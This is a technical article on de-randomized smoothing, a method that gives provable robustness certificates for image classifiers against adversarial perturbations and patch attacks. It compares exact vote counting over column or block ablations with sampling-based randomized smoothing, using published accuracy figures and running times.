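# De-randomized smoothing: robustness certificates from a fixed set of votes instead of random samples

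## Randomized smoothing and the cost of its certificates

De-randomized smoothing is a family of methods for proving that an attacker cannot change a machine-learning classifier's answer by altering its input within stated limits. It is based on randomized smoothing, which estimates a similar guarantee from thousands of random samples per input, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is false. De-randomized methods instead count all the votes in a fixed set. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the idea also works for computer files, training sets and text.

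Both methods address adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a trained classifier answer wrongly. Many proposed defences withstood existing attacks but failed against stronger ones developed later. A certificate is a proof that no alteration of a stated kind and size changes the prediction for a given input, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certified radius is the size of the largest alteration it covers. Depending on the threat, researchers measure this size by Euclidean length (ℓ2 distance), the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), the number of changed coordinates (ℓ0), or the side length of a square patch. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a classifier gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that also carry a certificate at a stated radius.

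Proving this about a neural network directly is hard, because the proof has to follow the alteration through every layer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact verification method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, still describe deterministic certification as scaling poorly to large models. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by treating the network as a black box. The network becomes the base classifier, which labels many noisy copies of the input. The smoothed classifier, to which the certificate applies, returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often over all noisy copies.

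### The Gaussian theorem

Let f be the base classifier and x the input. Add to each coordinate of x an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Over all such noise, f returns its most likely class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

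R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It equals 0 at 0.5 and about 1.28 at 0.9, and it grows without limit, but very slowly, as its argument approaches 1. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from 0 to 1, or 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

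The proof considers the worst base classifier that fits the known probabilities. For a given alteration δ, the noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud, and the noisy copies of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. The worst classifier returns the top class with probability p_A on the original cloud and as rarely as possible on the shifted one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, it returns the top class wherever the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is lowest. For these two Gaussians, that ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. On the shifted cloud, it still returns the top class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). These bounds keep the top class ahead exactly when ‖δ‖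 < R.

An actual classifier attains the worst case, so improving the formula requires knowing more about f than the two probabilities. Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. had earlier proved guarantees for the same construction, with smaller radii.

The certified radius scales with the noise level σ, but more noise makes images harder for the base classifier to classify. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues got 77% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, with 42% certified at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1.0. At σ = 1.00, clean accuracy fell to 47%, with 34% certified at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1.0.

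### How the sampling algorithm works

The theorem requires p_A and p_B, but nobody can compute them exactly for a deep network, because Gaussian noise has infinitely many outcomes and no usable formula describes the network's response to them. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate them with a procedure called CERTIFY, the standard form of Monte Carlo certification, which runs as follows.

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies, n₀ = 100 by default, run them through the base classifier, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner.
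2. Draw a fresh and much larger set, n = 100,000 by default, and count how many of these copies the base classifier assigns to the guessed class.
3. Turn that count into a lower bound on p_A with the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence bound for a proportion. The bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001.
4. Skip the separate estimate of p_B. The runner-up cannot have more than what the winner leaves over, so p_B ≤ 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound in place of p_A.
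5. If the lower bound is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise return the class and the radius.

The two steps need separate draws because choosing the winner and measuring its share on the same copies would favour whichever class was overrepresented by chance, and the binomial bound would no longer hold. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, since the guessed class will then usually fall short of one half in step 2 and the procedure will abstain.

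The shortcut in step 4 can make CERTIFY abstain where the full formula would give a certificate. Suppose the true shares are 45% for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, with the rest spread over other classes. The full formula gives a radius of about 0.36σ, but CERTIFY abstains because the winner has no majority. Cohen and colleagues accepted this because they found that the votes that don't go to the winner mostly go to a single rival, in which case the shortcut reduces the radius only slightly.

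### Three costs

Sampling limits the certified radius even in the best case, when all n copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, the chance that all n copies receive it is pⁿ. The lower bound is the value of p at which this chance equals the permitted error, so pⁿ = 0.001 and p = 0.001^(1/n). Substituting this value into the radius formula gives the largest radius that any input can receive from n samples.

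| Samples n, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.999309 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.9999309 | 3.81σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million. These counts apply even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is therefore infinite.

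At the default settings, randomized smoothing takes 100,100 forward passes (evaluations of the base classifier) to certify one image. Cohen and colleagues measured 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take one card about 64 days. Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 samples, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy, with abstentions on 12% of the images.

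Later work has mostly cut the number of samples and used the saved computation to run larger models. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which puts a noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, used 10,000 samples instead of 100,000 because of limited computing power. According to its appendix, more samples would improve every result. Sun and colleagues also use 10,000. Standard smoothing still takes them 14.07 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a newer RTX 4090 card, since each sample now passes through a 50-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) certified only 100 ImageNet images with the same settings and reached 74% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. The progress came from better base classifiers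 and denoisers, used with the same certification procedure as in 2019.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified, and published results reflect the ceiling given in the table. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, no certificate can exceed 0.95, so Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at that noise level certifies 25% of images at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0. In Sun and colleagues' tests of a pretrained denoising model at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy is 11.22% at radius 1.50 and zero at 1.75, because the ceiling with 10,000 samples is 1.60. With 100,000 samples the ceiling would be 1.91, and some of those images might well have been certified at 1.75.

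The loss is smaller away from the ceiling. If 80% of the copies agree, the radius would be 0.84σ without estimation error, but the certified radius is about 0.70σ with 1,000 samples and about 0.83σ with 100,000. Estimation error therefore reduces the radius most for inputs on which the base classifier is most consistent, which are also the inputs with the largest radii.

The last of the three drawbacks is the chance that a certificate is false. With α = 0.001, a run over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images may produce up to ten false certificates on average, with no indication of which ones they are. No finite number of Gaussian samples brings this chance to zero, but it is the easiest of the three drawbacks to reduce. Tightening α to one in a million lowers the largest certifiable radius at 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to about 3.64σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy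 barely changes with α.

### Randomized ablation

Gaussian noise suits defences against attackers who change many pixels slightly. To defend against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, replaced added noise with masking. Their method keeps k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, and blanks out the rest. The base classifier is trained on these masked images, called ablations, and labels them. A blank has to look different from every real colour, so for grey images they encode a pixel of brightness s as (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0).

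The certificate rests on a simple observation. If the attacker has changed ρ pixels and none of them is among the k retained ones, then the ablation of the altered image is identical to the ablation of the original, and the base classifier must give the same label. Only the ablations that retain at least one changed pixel can differ. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid all the changed pixels, so the share of affected votes is

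Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. If the winning class has a share above 0.5 + Δ, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does to the ρ pixels. The argument holds for changes of any size and for any base classifier that gives identical inputs the same label.

Images in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. With k = 45, one changed pixel affects 5.7% of the votes and eight affect 37.8%, so a certificate for eight pixels requires the winning class to have more than 87.8% of the votes. Twelve changed pixels would affect just over half the votes, so even a unanimous vote couldn't give a certificate for twelve. Keeping fewer pixels reduces Δ but gives the base classifier less information. Levine and Feizi measured 32% clean accuracy at k = 5. At k = 45 it was 96.7%, with a median certificate of 8 pixels, and at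 k = 100 it was 98.8%, with a median of 4. The best median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 7 pixels, at 78.3% clean accuracy, and on a sample of 400 ImageNet images it was 16 pixels, at 61%.

These figures also come from sampling. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 ablations to pick the winner and 10,000 to bound its share, allowing a 0.05 chance of error. When they repeated the certification for MNIST and ImageNet with 100,000 samples and a 0.001 chance of error, the medians did not change. Estimation error therefore mattered little for a median image under this method, and the main drawbacks of sampling were the number of forward passes and the remaining chance of error.

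Unlike Gaussian noise, ablation has a finite number of outcomes, so in principle one could try them all and get an exact answer. Levine and Feizi (2020) calculated in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that choosing 45 pixels out of 784 allows about 4×10^73 ablations.

### Why a fixed random seed does not help

Drawing the noise once and reusing it for every input removes the randomness, but the resulting classifier has no certificate. One can fix the random seed, store the noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_N, and define the classifier as the majority vote over x + ε₁, …, x + ε_N. This classifier is deterministic, and N forward passes evaluate it completely.

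A nearby input x′ = x + δ has the noisy copies x + δ + ε₁, …, x + δ + ε_N. One of these coincides with a noisy copy of x only if δ equals the difference between two of the stored noise vectors. There are at most N(N − 1) such nonzero differences, but the attacker can choose δ from a continuum that includes arbitrarily small changes. So for nearly every δ, the two sets of copies don't overlap. An arbitrary base classifier may then return class A on every copy of x and class B on every copy of x′, which flips all N votes.

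The Gaussian theorem does not justify the scheme, because it concerns probabilities under the full Gaussian distribution. Consider a base classifier that returns A on exactly the N stored noisy copies of x and B everywhere else. The fixed vote at x is unanimous for A, but under true Gaussian noise the probability of A is zero. CERTIFY, run with those same 100,000 stored vectors, would still report class A with a radius of 3.81σ. Real networks vary more smoothly than this, but a certificate that assumes nothing about the base classifier must hold for every possible one. Assuming smoothness would require proving it, which randomized smoothing was supposed to avoid.

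The problem is that the two sets of noisy copies do not overlap, and this can happen even with infinitely many noise values. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, give an example with two coordinates that both receive the same random number, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The base classifier returns 1 when the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0.8, 0.2) the difference is always 0.6, so every vote is 1. For (0.6, 0.4) it is always 0.2, so every vote is 0. Because the noise is shared, the copies of each input lie on a line, and the two lines do not intersect. The vote share therefore changes by 1 between inputs that are 0.4 apart in ℓ1 distance, whereas with independent noise on each coordinate it could have changed by at most 0.4.

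Computer arithmetic can produce the same effect by accident. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, observed that after noise is added to a number, rounding leaves traces that reveal the original. They built a base classifier that subtracts a stored value from its input, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is unchanged. With σ = 0.5, the sampling procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around the value 210/255, although the smoothed classifier returns a different class at 0, only about 0.82 away.

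The failure is even clearer in a version for whole images, which gets a certified radius of 3.81 around a stored CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1. Raising 512 randomly chosen values of that image by one brightness level, an ℓ2 distance below 0.09, lowers the vote share from nearly 1 to at most 0.2. This happens because, in ordinary floating-point numbers, the noisy copies of two almost identical images hardly overlap. For quantized inputs, whose values lie on a finite grid as image pixels do, Voráček and Hein give a corrected sampling procedure that needs almost no extra computation. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual procedure, so the published figures are probably not far off. Still, the example shows that a sampled certificate can fail for reasons that α does not cover.

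### What de-randomized smoothing requires

De-randomized smoothing computes the vote shares exactly, usually by evaluating every possible noise outcome. It needs a noise distribution that has few enough outcomes to try them all and that limits how many of them an attacker can influence.

Suppose an input can be turned into a noisy or masked copy in N equally likely ways, and any alteration the attacker may make changes at most Δ of the N copies. The base classifier's vote on an unchanged copy stays the same, so the leading class loses at most Δ votes and any rival gains at most Δ. If the leading class is ahead of every rival by more than 2Δ votes, it therefore also wins on the altered input. This proof only counts votes, involves no confidence level, and holds for any base classifier.

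The schemes described so far each lack one of the two properties. Random ablation limits the attacker well but has far too many outcomes. Stored Gaussian vectors are few, but Δ equals N. A single fixed mask would need just one forward pass, but an attacker who alters a visible pixel would control the only vote. Coarser noise doesn't help either if each pixel's noise is drawn independently. With only two possible noise values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the number of outcomes has 925 digits. The outcomes for different pixels have to depend on one another, in a way that still makes the copies of nearby inputs coincide.

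An exact count also allows a weaker condition than the one CERTIFY uses. With N = 100 votes and Δ = 10, a class with 45 votes is certified if the runner-up has 20, because the lead of 25 exceeds 2Δ = 20. The majority rule would require more than 60 votes. A sampling method could also compare classes this way, but it would have to bound every class's share at once, and Levine and Feizi point out that the estimation error then grows with the number of classes.

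Exact vote shares usually come from enumerating every outcome of the noise. For simple base classifiers, such as linear models, a formula can give the shares even when there are too many outcomes to list, and something similar works for decision stumps under Gaussian noise. For deep networks, the noise has to be changed so that it has few enough outcomes to enumerate. Levine and Feizi, who named the approach, started with an attacker who can change only one square patch of the image. Their masks keep a single band of adjacent columns. A CIFAR-10 image has only 32 positions for such a band, so an exact certificate takes 32 forward passes.

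## Image patches: a vote over every column or block

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses one m × m square anywhere in an image, even on top of the main object, and sets the pixels inside it to any values. The pixels outside the square don't change. The attacker is also assumed to know the classifier in full. This is a simple model of physical attacks such as a sticker on a stop sign, which a driver would ignore but which can make a classifier misread the sign. Levine and Feizi cite an attack that cut accuracy on ImageNet to 0% with a 42 × 42 patch on 299 × 299 images, about 2% of the area.

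Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that a certificate for square patches also covers every shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker can leave some of its pixels unchanged. They also showed why a proof is useful here by attacking two earlier defences that tried to find and suppress patches before classification. Against a standard attack with 42 × 42 patches, the two defences kept 78% and 56% accuracy on ImageNet. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners.

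Randomized ablation, which keeps k scattered pixels, already gives a certificate against patches, because a 5 × 5 patch changes at most 25 pixels. But this certificate guarantees more than is needed, since it also covers 25 changed pixels scattered over the image. When Levine and Feizi applied it to 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it certified 13.3% of images with 25 retained pixels and none with 50. They certified many more images by keeping adjacent pixels, since the attacked pixels are adjacent too. If 128 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image are chosen at random, about 97% of the choices include part of a given 5 × 5 patch. A band of four whole columns also holds 128 pixels, but only 25% of such bands touch the patch.

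### Columns, blocks and vote counts

For an image h pixels high and w pixels wide, a column ablation keeps b adjacent columns, starting at column x, and masks the rest. The starting position x runs over all w columns, and a band that extends past the right edge continues at the left edge. With w = 32 and b = 4, for instance, the band that starts at column 31 keeps columns 31, 32, 1 and 2. A block ablation keeps a b × b square and wraps around in both directions. The number of votes N is therefore w for columns and h × w for blocks.

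The base classifier labels all N ablations, and n_c is the number of votes for class c. If two classes tie for the most votes, the smoothed classifier returns the one with the lower index.

To count the votes an attacker can influence, suppose the patch covers columns i to i + m − 1. A band covering columns x to x + b − 1 touches the patch if it starts no later than the patch's last column and ends no earlier than its first. This holds for every x from i − b + 1 to i + m − 1, which makes m + b − 1 positions. Because of the wrap-around, the number is the same when the patch lies at the edge of the image. For blocks, the same condition has to hold both horizontally and vertically, so the count is squared:

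Δ = m + b − 1 for columns,

Δ = (m + b − 1)² for blocks.

The column formula does not depend on the patch's height, so a column certificate for an m × m patch also covers any change within m adjacent columns, from the top of the image to the bottom.

### The certificate

Let x be the original image, c the class that the smoothed classifier returns for it, and x′ a version of x with a patch. At most Δ votes differ between x and x′, so for every rival class c′,

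n_c(x′) ≥ n_c(x) − Δ and n_c′(x′) ≤ n_c′(x) + Δ.

Class c therefore still wins on x′ if, for every rival c′,

n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 2Δ + 1[c > c′].

The last term is 1 if c comes after c′ in the list of classes and 0 if it comes before. It matters only when the lead is exactly 2Δ, because the attacker can then force a tie. A conference reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper objected that the theorems were "simple counting arguments" and saw no technical contribution in them.

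On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a patch with m = 5 can change 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes when b = 4. For example, a patch over columns 10 to 14 overlaps the bands that start at columns 7 to 14. Suppose 22 bands vote "ship", 6 vote "truck" and 4 vote for other classes. The worst patch moves 8 votes from "ship" to "truck", which leaves 14 each. "Ship" wins the tie because it comes before "truck" in the CIFAR-10 list, so its lead of 16 is enough. "Truck" would need a lead of 17 over "ship" because it would lose a tie.

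The vote counts do not depend on m, so the same 32 forward passes also give the largest patch that the certificate covers. Let L be the smallest value of n_c − n_c′ − 1[c > c′] over all rivals. Solving 2Δ ≤ L for m gives

m = ⌊L/2⌋ − b + 1 for columns,

m = ⌊√(L/2)⌋ − b + 1 for blocks,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and a result below 1 means that there is no certificate. In the example, L = 16 and the largest certified patch is 5 × 5. A unanimous vote with b = 4 would certify a patch of side 12 or 13, depending on the tie rule.

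The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it ignores where the votes lie. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with 11 votes in a row, of which the third, sixth and ninth are wrong, and an attacker who can change any three consecutive votes. The lead is 8 − 3 = 5, short of the required 6, so there is no certificate. But any three consecutive votes already include a wrong one, so the attacker can turn only two correct votes, and the correct class still wins by 6 to 5. Checking each patch position separately would certify such cases without any further forward passes. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses bounds of this kind to combine votes over rows, columns and blocks. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, the combination certified 57.8% of images, against 57.1%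 for the simple condition, which therefore loses little here.

The vote can also certify an image that may already contain a patch. If the received image has a sufficient lead, every image that differs from it by one patch gets the same label, including the clean original. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, note that earlier defences based on covering up the patch cannot certify an image whose patch has changed the underlying model's prediction. An attacker may still be able to prevent certification, because a patch can reduce the lead by 2Δ. The altered image is sure to keep a certificate only if the original had a lead of about 4Δ, which would take all 32 votes in the example above.

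### Letting the base classifier abstain

Some ablations contain nothing useful. The edge columns of an MNIST digit are usually black, and a classifier that must choose a class will give all these blank bands the same arbitrary label. Levine and Feizi therefore replaced the single vote with a threshold θ. The network gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and every class that scores at least θ gets a vote. If no class reaches θ, the base classifier abstains. With θ = 0.3, one ablation can produce votes for up to three classes. Multiple votes are meant for tasks with many classes, where the correct class may often score near the top without ranking first.

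The certificate holds unchanged. Each ablation adds 0 or 1 to each class's count, so altering Δ ablations changes each count by at most Δ. The proof does not require the counts to add up to N.

The threshold would work poorly with sampling, because CERTIFY counts every vote that the winner does not get as a vote for a single rival, and this would include abstentions. If one sample could vote for several classes, this shortcut would be invalid, because the classes' shares could add up to more than 1. An exact count does not need the shortcut, so the threshold does not cause these problems.

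On MNIST with b = 2 and 5 × 5 patches, the threshold raised certified accuracy on the validation images from 19.2% to 53.2% and clean accuracy from 72.8% to 96.8%. On CIFAR-10 with b = 4, it raised certified accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.1%, probably because a strip of a photograph nearly always contains some information.

### Results, and the comparison with interval bounds

Chiang and colleagues had published the first certified defence against patches earlier in 2020. It uses interval bound propagation. For one patch position, the method lets every pixel in the patch take any value from 0 to 1, then computes, layer by layer, intervals that must contain the network's outputs. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can cause an error. The defence must repeat this check for all (w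 − m + 1)² positions, or 784 for a 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10.

These intervals are generally much wider than the true range of outputs, so the network needs special training to keep them narrow, which limits its size and accuracy. Chiang and colleagues wrote that their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The column vote can use an ordinary network trained on masked images. Levine and Feizi used standard image classifiers, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with extra input channels to mark the masked pixels. Training took about 2.5 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 15.4 for the interval method on the same type of GPU.

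| Dataset and patch size | Column vote: certified accuracy (clean accuracy) | Interval bounds: certified accuracy (clean accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 52.4% (96.5%) | 60.4% (92.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 57.6% (83.8%) | 30.3% (47.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | 13.9% (44.6%) | not feasible |

On CIFAR-10, the column vote nearly doubled certified accuracy and raised clean accuracy by 36 percentage points. Other groups got similar figures for the same method. Zhou and colleagues retrained it and measured 57.1% certified and 84.2% clean accuracy, and Xiang and colleagues report 56.2% and 83.9%.

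On MNIST, the older method's certified accuracy is 8 points higher, and Chiang and colleagues report an even higher figure, 62.0%, elsewhere in their paper. MNIST probably suits interval bounds because a small network can solve it, whereas a band two pixels wide shows only fragments of a digit's strokes. The column vote has higher clean accuracy on MNIST, so the better method depends on how likely an attack is.

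The ImageNet result was the first patch certificate at that scale, but it is weak. The column vote certifies only 13.9% of images, and its clean accuracy is more than 30 points below the 76.1% that an undefended ResNet-50 reaches in Xiang and colleagues' tests. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 test images, so the 13.9% is uncertain by about two points either way.

The large number of classes seems to be the main difficulty, more than the size of the images. Xiang and colleagues also tested the column vote on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With patches covering 2% of the pixels, it certified 79.1% of the images there, compared with 14.0% on the full ImageNet. A strip 25 pixels wide is often enough to tell a few dissimilar classes apart, but not to tell a thousand apart. Newer defences that cover up the patch do far better with stronger networks. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report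 75.5% on ImageNet at the same patch size in *CertMask*.

### Choosing the width of the band

A wider band shows the base classifier more of the image, but more of the band positions overlap the patch. The validation results for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, with θ = 0.3, show both effects.

| Band width b | Affected votes Δ, out of 32 | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
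| 1 | 5 | 10 or 11 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 or 13 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 or 17 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 20 or 21 | 87.9% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 or 25 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 or 31 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Certified accuracy changes little between b = 3 and b = 6, so a larger b in this range can add several points of clean accuracy for a small loss of certified accuracy. At b = 13, the required lead would be 34 votes, which is more than the total, so no image could be certified. Certified accuracy is far more sensitive to b on MNIST, where the best width is b = 2. At b = 9, it falls to 8.2%, although clean accuracy reaches 98.8%.

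Certified accuracy can be misleading when the ablation retains very few pixels. On MNIST, with a single retained pixel and no threshold, clean accuracy and certified accuracy are both 10.80%. The classifier probably returns the same digit for every image. No patch could then change its answer, so every image of that digit would count as certified.

The best width did not seem to depend on the patch size m, so one trained network can be used for a range of patch sizes. The defender also does not have to guess m in advance, because the prediction does not use it. This is an advantage over PatchGuard, which masks a region of a chosen size. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), PatchGuard's guarantee disappears for patches even slightly larger than that region.

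Columns gave better certificates than blocks. The difference was small on CIFAR-10, where the best block setting certified 56.1% of validation images and the best column setting 58.1%. The best block on CIFAR-10 is 12 pixels wide, so a 5 × 5 patch affects 16² = 256 of the 1,024 votes, the same 25% as with a four-column band. The columns still certified more images while retaining slightly fewer pixels, perhaps because a column crosses the whole height of the image and passes through more varied parts of it. On MNIST, columns certified 53.2%, rows 45.3% and blocks 44.0%.

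Levine and Feizi also tried keeping several separate pieces of each MNIST image. Two 4 × 4 blocks certified 43.4% of images, almost as many as the best single block, but two single-pixel columns certified only 39.2%. Additional pieces give the base classifier a more varied view, but each one also raises the chance of including part of the patch.

### Exact counting against sampling

To separate the effect of exact counting from that of keeping whole columns, Levine and Feizi also ran the column scheme with the standard sampling procedure. This version drew 1,000 random bands to choose the winning class and 10,000 more to bound its share of the vote, at 95% confidence. In the exact count, each band had one vote and could not abstain. With the best band width for each version, exact counting certified 57.36% of CIFAR-10 validation images and sampling certified 50.38%. On MNIST, the figures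 were 22.20% and 16.32%.

This gap arises partly because the exact version has no estimation error, and partly because it uses a plurality rule (a lead of 2Δ over the runner-up) while the sampling procedure uses a majority rule (a share above one half plus Δ). At b = 4, the majority rule needs at least 25 of the 32 votes. Under the plurality rule, 18 votes can be enough if the remaining 14 are spread evenly over the nine other classes.

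A rough calculation suggests that the rule accounts for nearly all of the gap. With 10,000 samples, the lower bound on a share near 75% is typically about 0.7 percentage points too low, while one vote in 32 is 3.1 points. An image with 25 votes has a true share of 78.1%, so its lower bound will almost always be above the required 75%. The sampled procedure therefore certifies nearly the same images as an exact count with a majority rule would. Levine and Feizi did not report results for an exact count with a majority rule, which would have settled the question.

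The results at different widths fit this explanation.

| Band width b (CIFAR-10) | Exact count, plurality rule | Sampling, majority rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 38.2% | 12.8 |
| 4 | 57.4% | 49.6% | 7.8 |
| 6 | 55.7% | 50.4% | 5.3 |
| 8 | 53.0% | 48.9% | 4.1 |
| 11 | 45.9% | 43.3% | 2.6 |

The sampling error is small at every width, but the gap between the two rules shrinks steadily as the bands widen. Narrow bands scatter the votes, which a majority rule penalizes. At b = 11, both rules require an almost unanimous vote, so the choice between them matters much less.

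So the gain in certified accuracy comes mainly from knowing every class's vote count, which makes the plurality rule easy to use. Evaluating each ablation once also removes sampling error and takes less computation. The sampled version allows a 5% chance of error per image and uses 11,000 forward passes on an image with only 32 different ablations, so it evaluates each one about 344 times on average.

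Sampling can still perform comparably with a different set of ablations. Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness Against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Randomized Cropping*, classify random crops of the image and report better certified accuracy and faster inference than earlier patch defences on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* describes randomized cropping as performing similarly to the column vote, with better guarantees when the attacker can also transform the patch.

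### Running time

Levine and Feizi measured the following times on Nvidia 2080 Ti cards. The number of forward passes follows from the image size.

| Method and dataset | Forward passes per image | GPU-seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Columns, MNIST | 28 | 0.0013 |
| Blocks, MNIST | 784 | 0.0096 |
| Columns, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 0.0062 |
| Blocks, CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.170 |
| Columns, ImageNet | 299 | 2.49 |

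The column vote computes certificates about 2,400 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 44 times faster on ImageNet than Cohen and colleagues' Gaussian method does on the same type of GPU. These ratios are rough because the networks and the attacks differ. With the column vote, one GPU could certify the whole ImageNet validation set in about a day and a half.

Gaussian smoothing is faster than the column vote for a prediction without a certificate, since 100 samples are enough. The column vote still needs all 299 passes, because the smoothed classifier is defined as the vote over all of them. This takes 2.49 seconds per image, which is too slow for a camera feed. A block vote would take about 12 minutes at the same time per pass, because a 299 × 299 image has 89,401 block positions. Levine and Feizi tested only columns on ImageNet.

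### Changes outside the guarantee

The certificate covers one patch. Two separate 5 × 5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 bands in the CIFAR-10 example, which could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Both patches are still covered if they fit inside a single region no wider than the certified size, but patches far apart need a very large region. The guarantee also assumes that nothing outside the patch changes, so a sticker that casts a shadow beyond its own edges is not fully covered.

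The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. A wrong label is certified too if its lead in the vote is large enough. Certified accuracy doesn't count such images as successes, but someone using the classifier on new images has no true labels to check against.

The guarantee does not cover small changes to every pixel. Such changes alter every band, so Δ equals N and the lead can never be large enough. Levine and Feizi tested the column vote on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a standard gradient attack that changes each pixel by a limited amount. The column vote was less accurate under this attack than an undefended network, though they did not consider the difference dramatic.

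On the same 500 images, they also attacked the column vote with 5 × 5 patches to see how well it holds up on images it can't certify. Each vote is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient for an attack. They therefore attacked the average of the network's class scores and checked at each step whether the actual vote had changed. With 80 random starting patches per image and 150 steps from each, the accuracy stayed above the certified level and well above that of the undefended network. A stronger attack might reduce it further, but not below the certified accuracy on those images.

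## Making the patch vote fast enough to use

The column vote takes one forward pass for every column of pixels. Researchers usually scale ImageNet photographs to 224 × 224 pixels, so each prediction takes 224 passes, about two orders of magnitude more computation than an undefended network needs. Most of this computation is wasted on masked pixels, because a band 19 pixels wide leaves only 8.5% of the image visible and a standard convolutional network computes as much for each masked pixel as for each visible one.

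Hadi Salman, Saachi Jain and colleagues at MIT reduced the computation in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. Their method, Smoothed ViT, keeps Levine and Feizi's vote and certificate but uses a network that can skip masked regions. It can also vote over fewer bands.

### Dropping masked tokens

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into squares of p × p pixels, usually 16 × 16. It turns each square into a token, a list of d numbers that also encodes the square's position. Two kinds of operation then process the tokens. Attention compares every token with every other one, so its cost grows with the square of the number of tokens. Fully connected operations treat each token separately, at a cost proportional to d². For an image h pixels high and w wide, one forward pass therefore costs on the order of

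(hw/p²)² d + (hw/p²) d².

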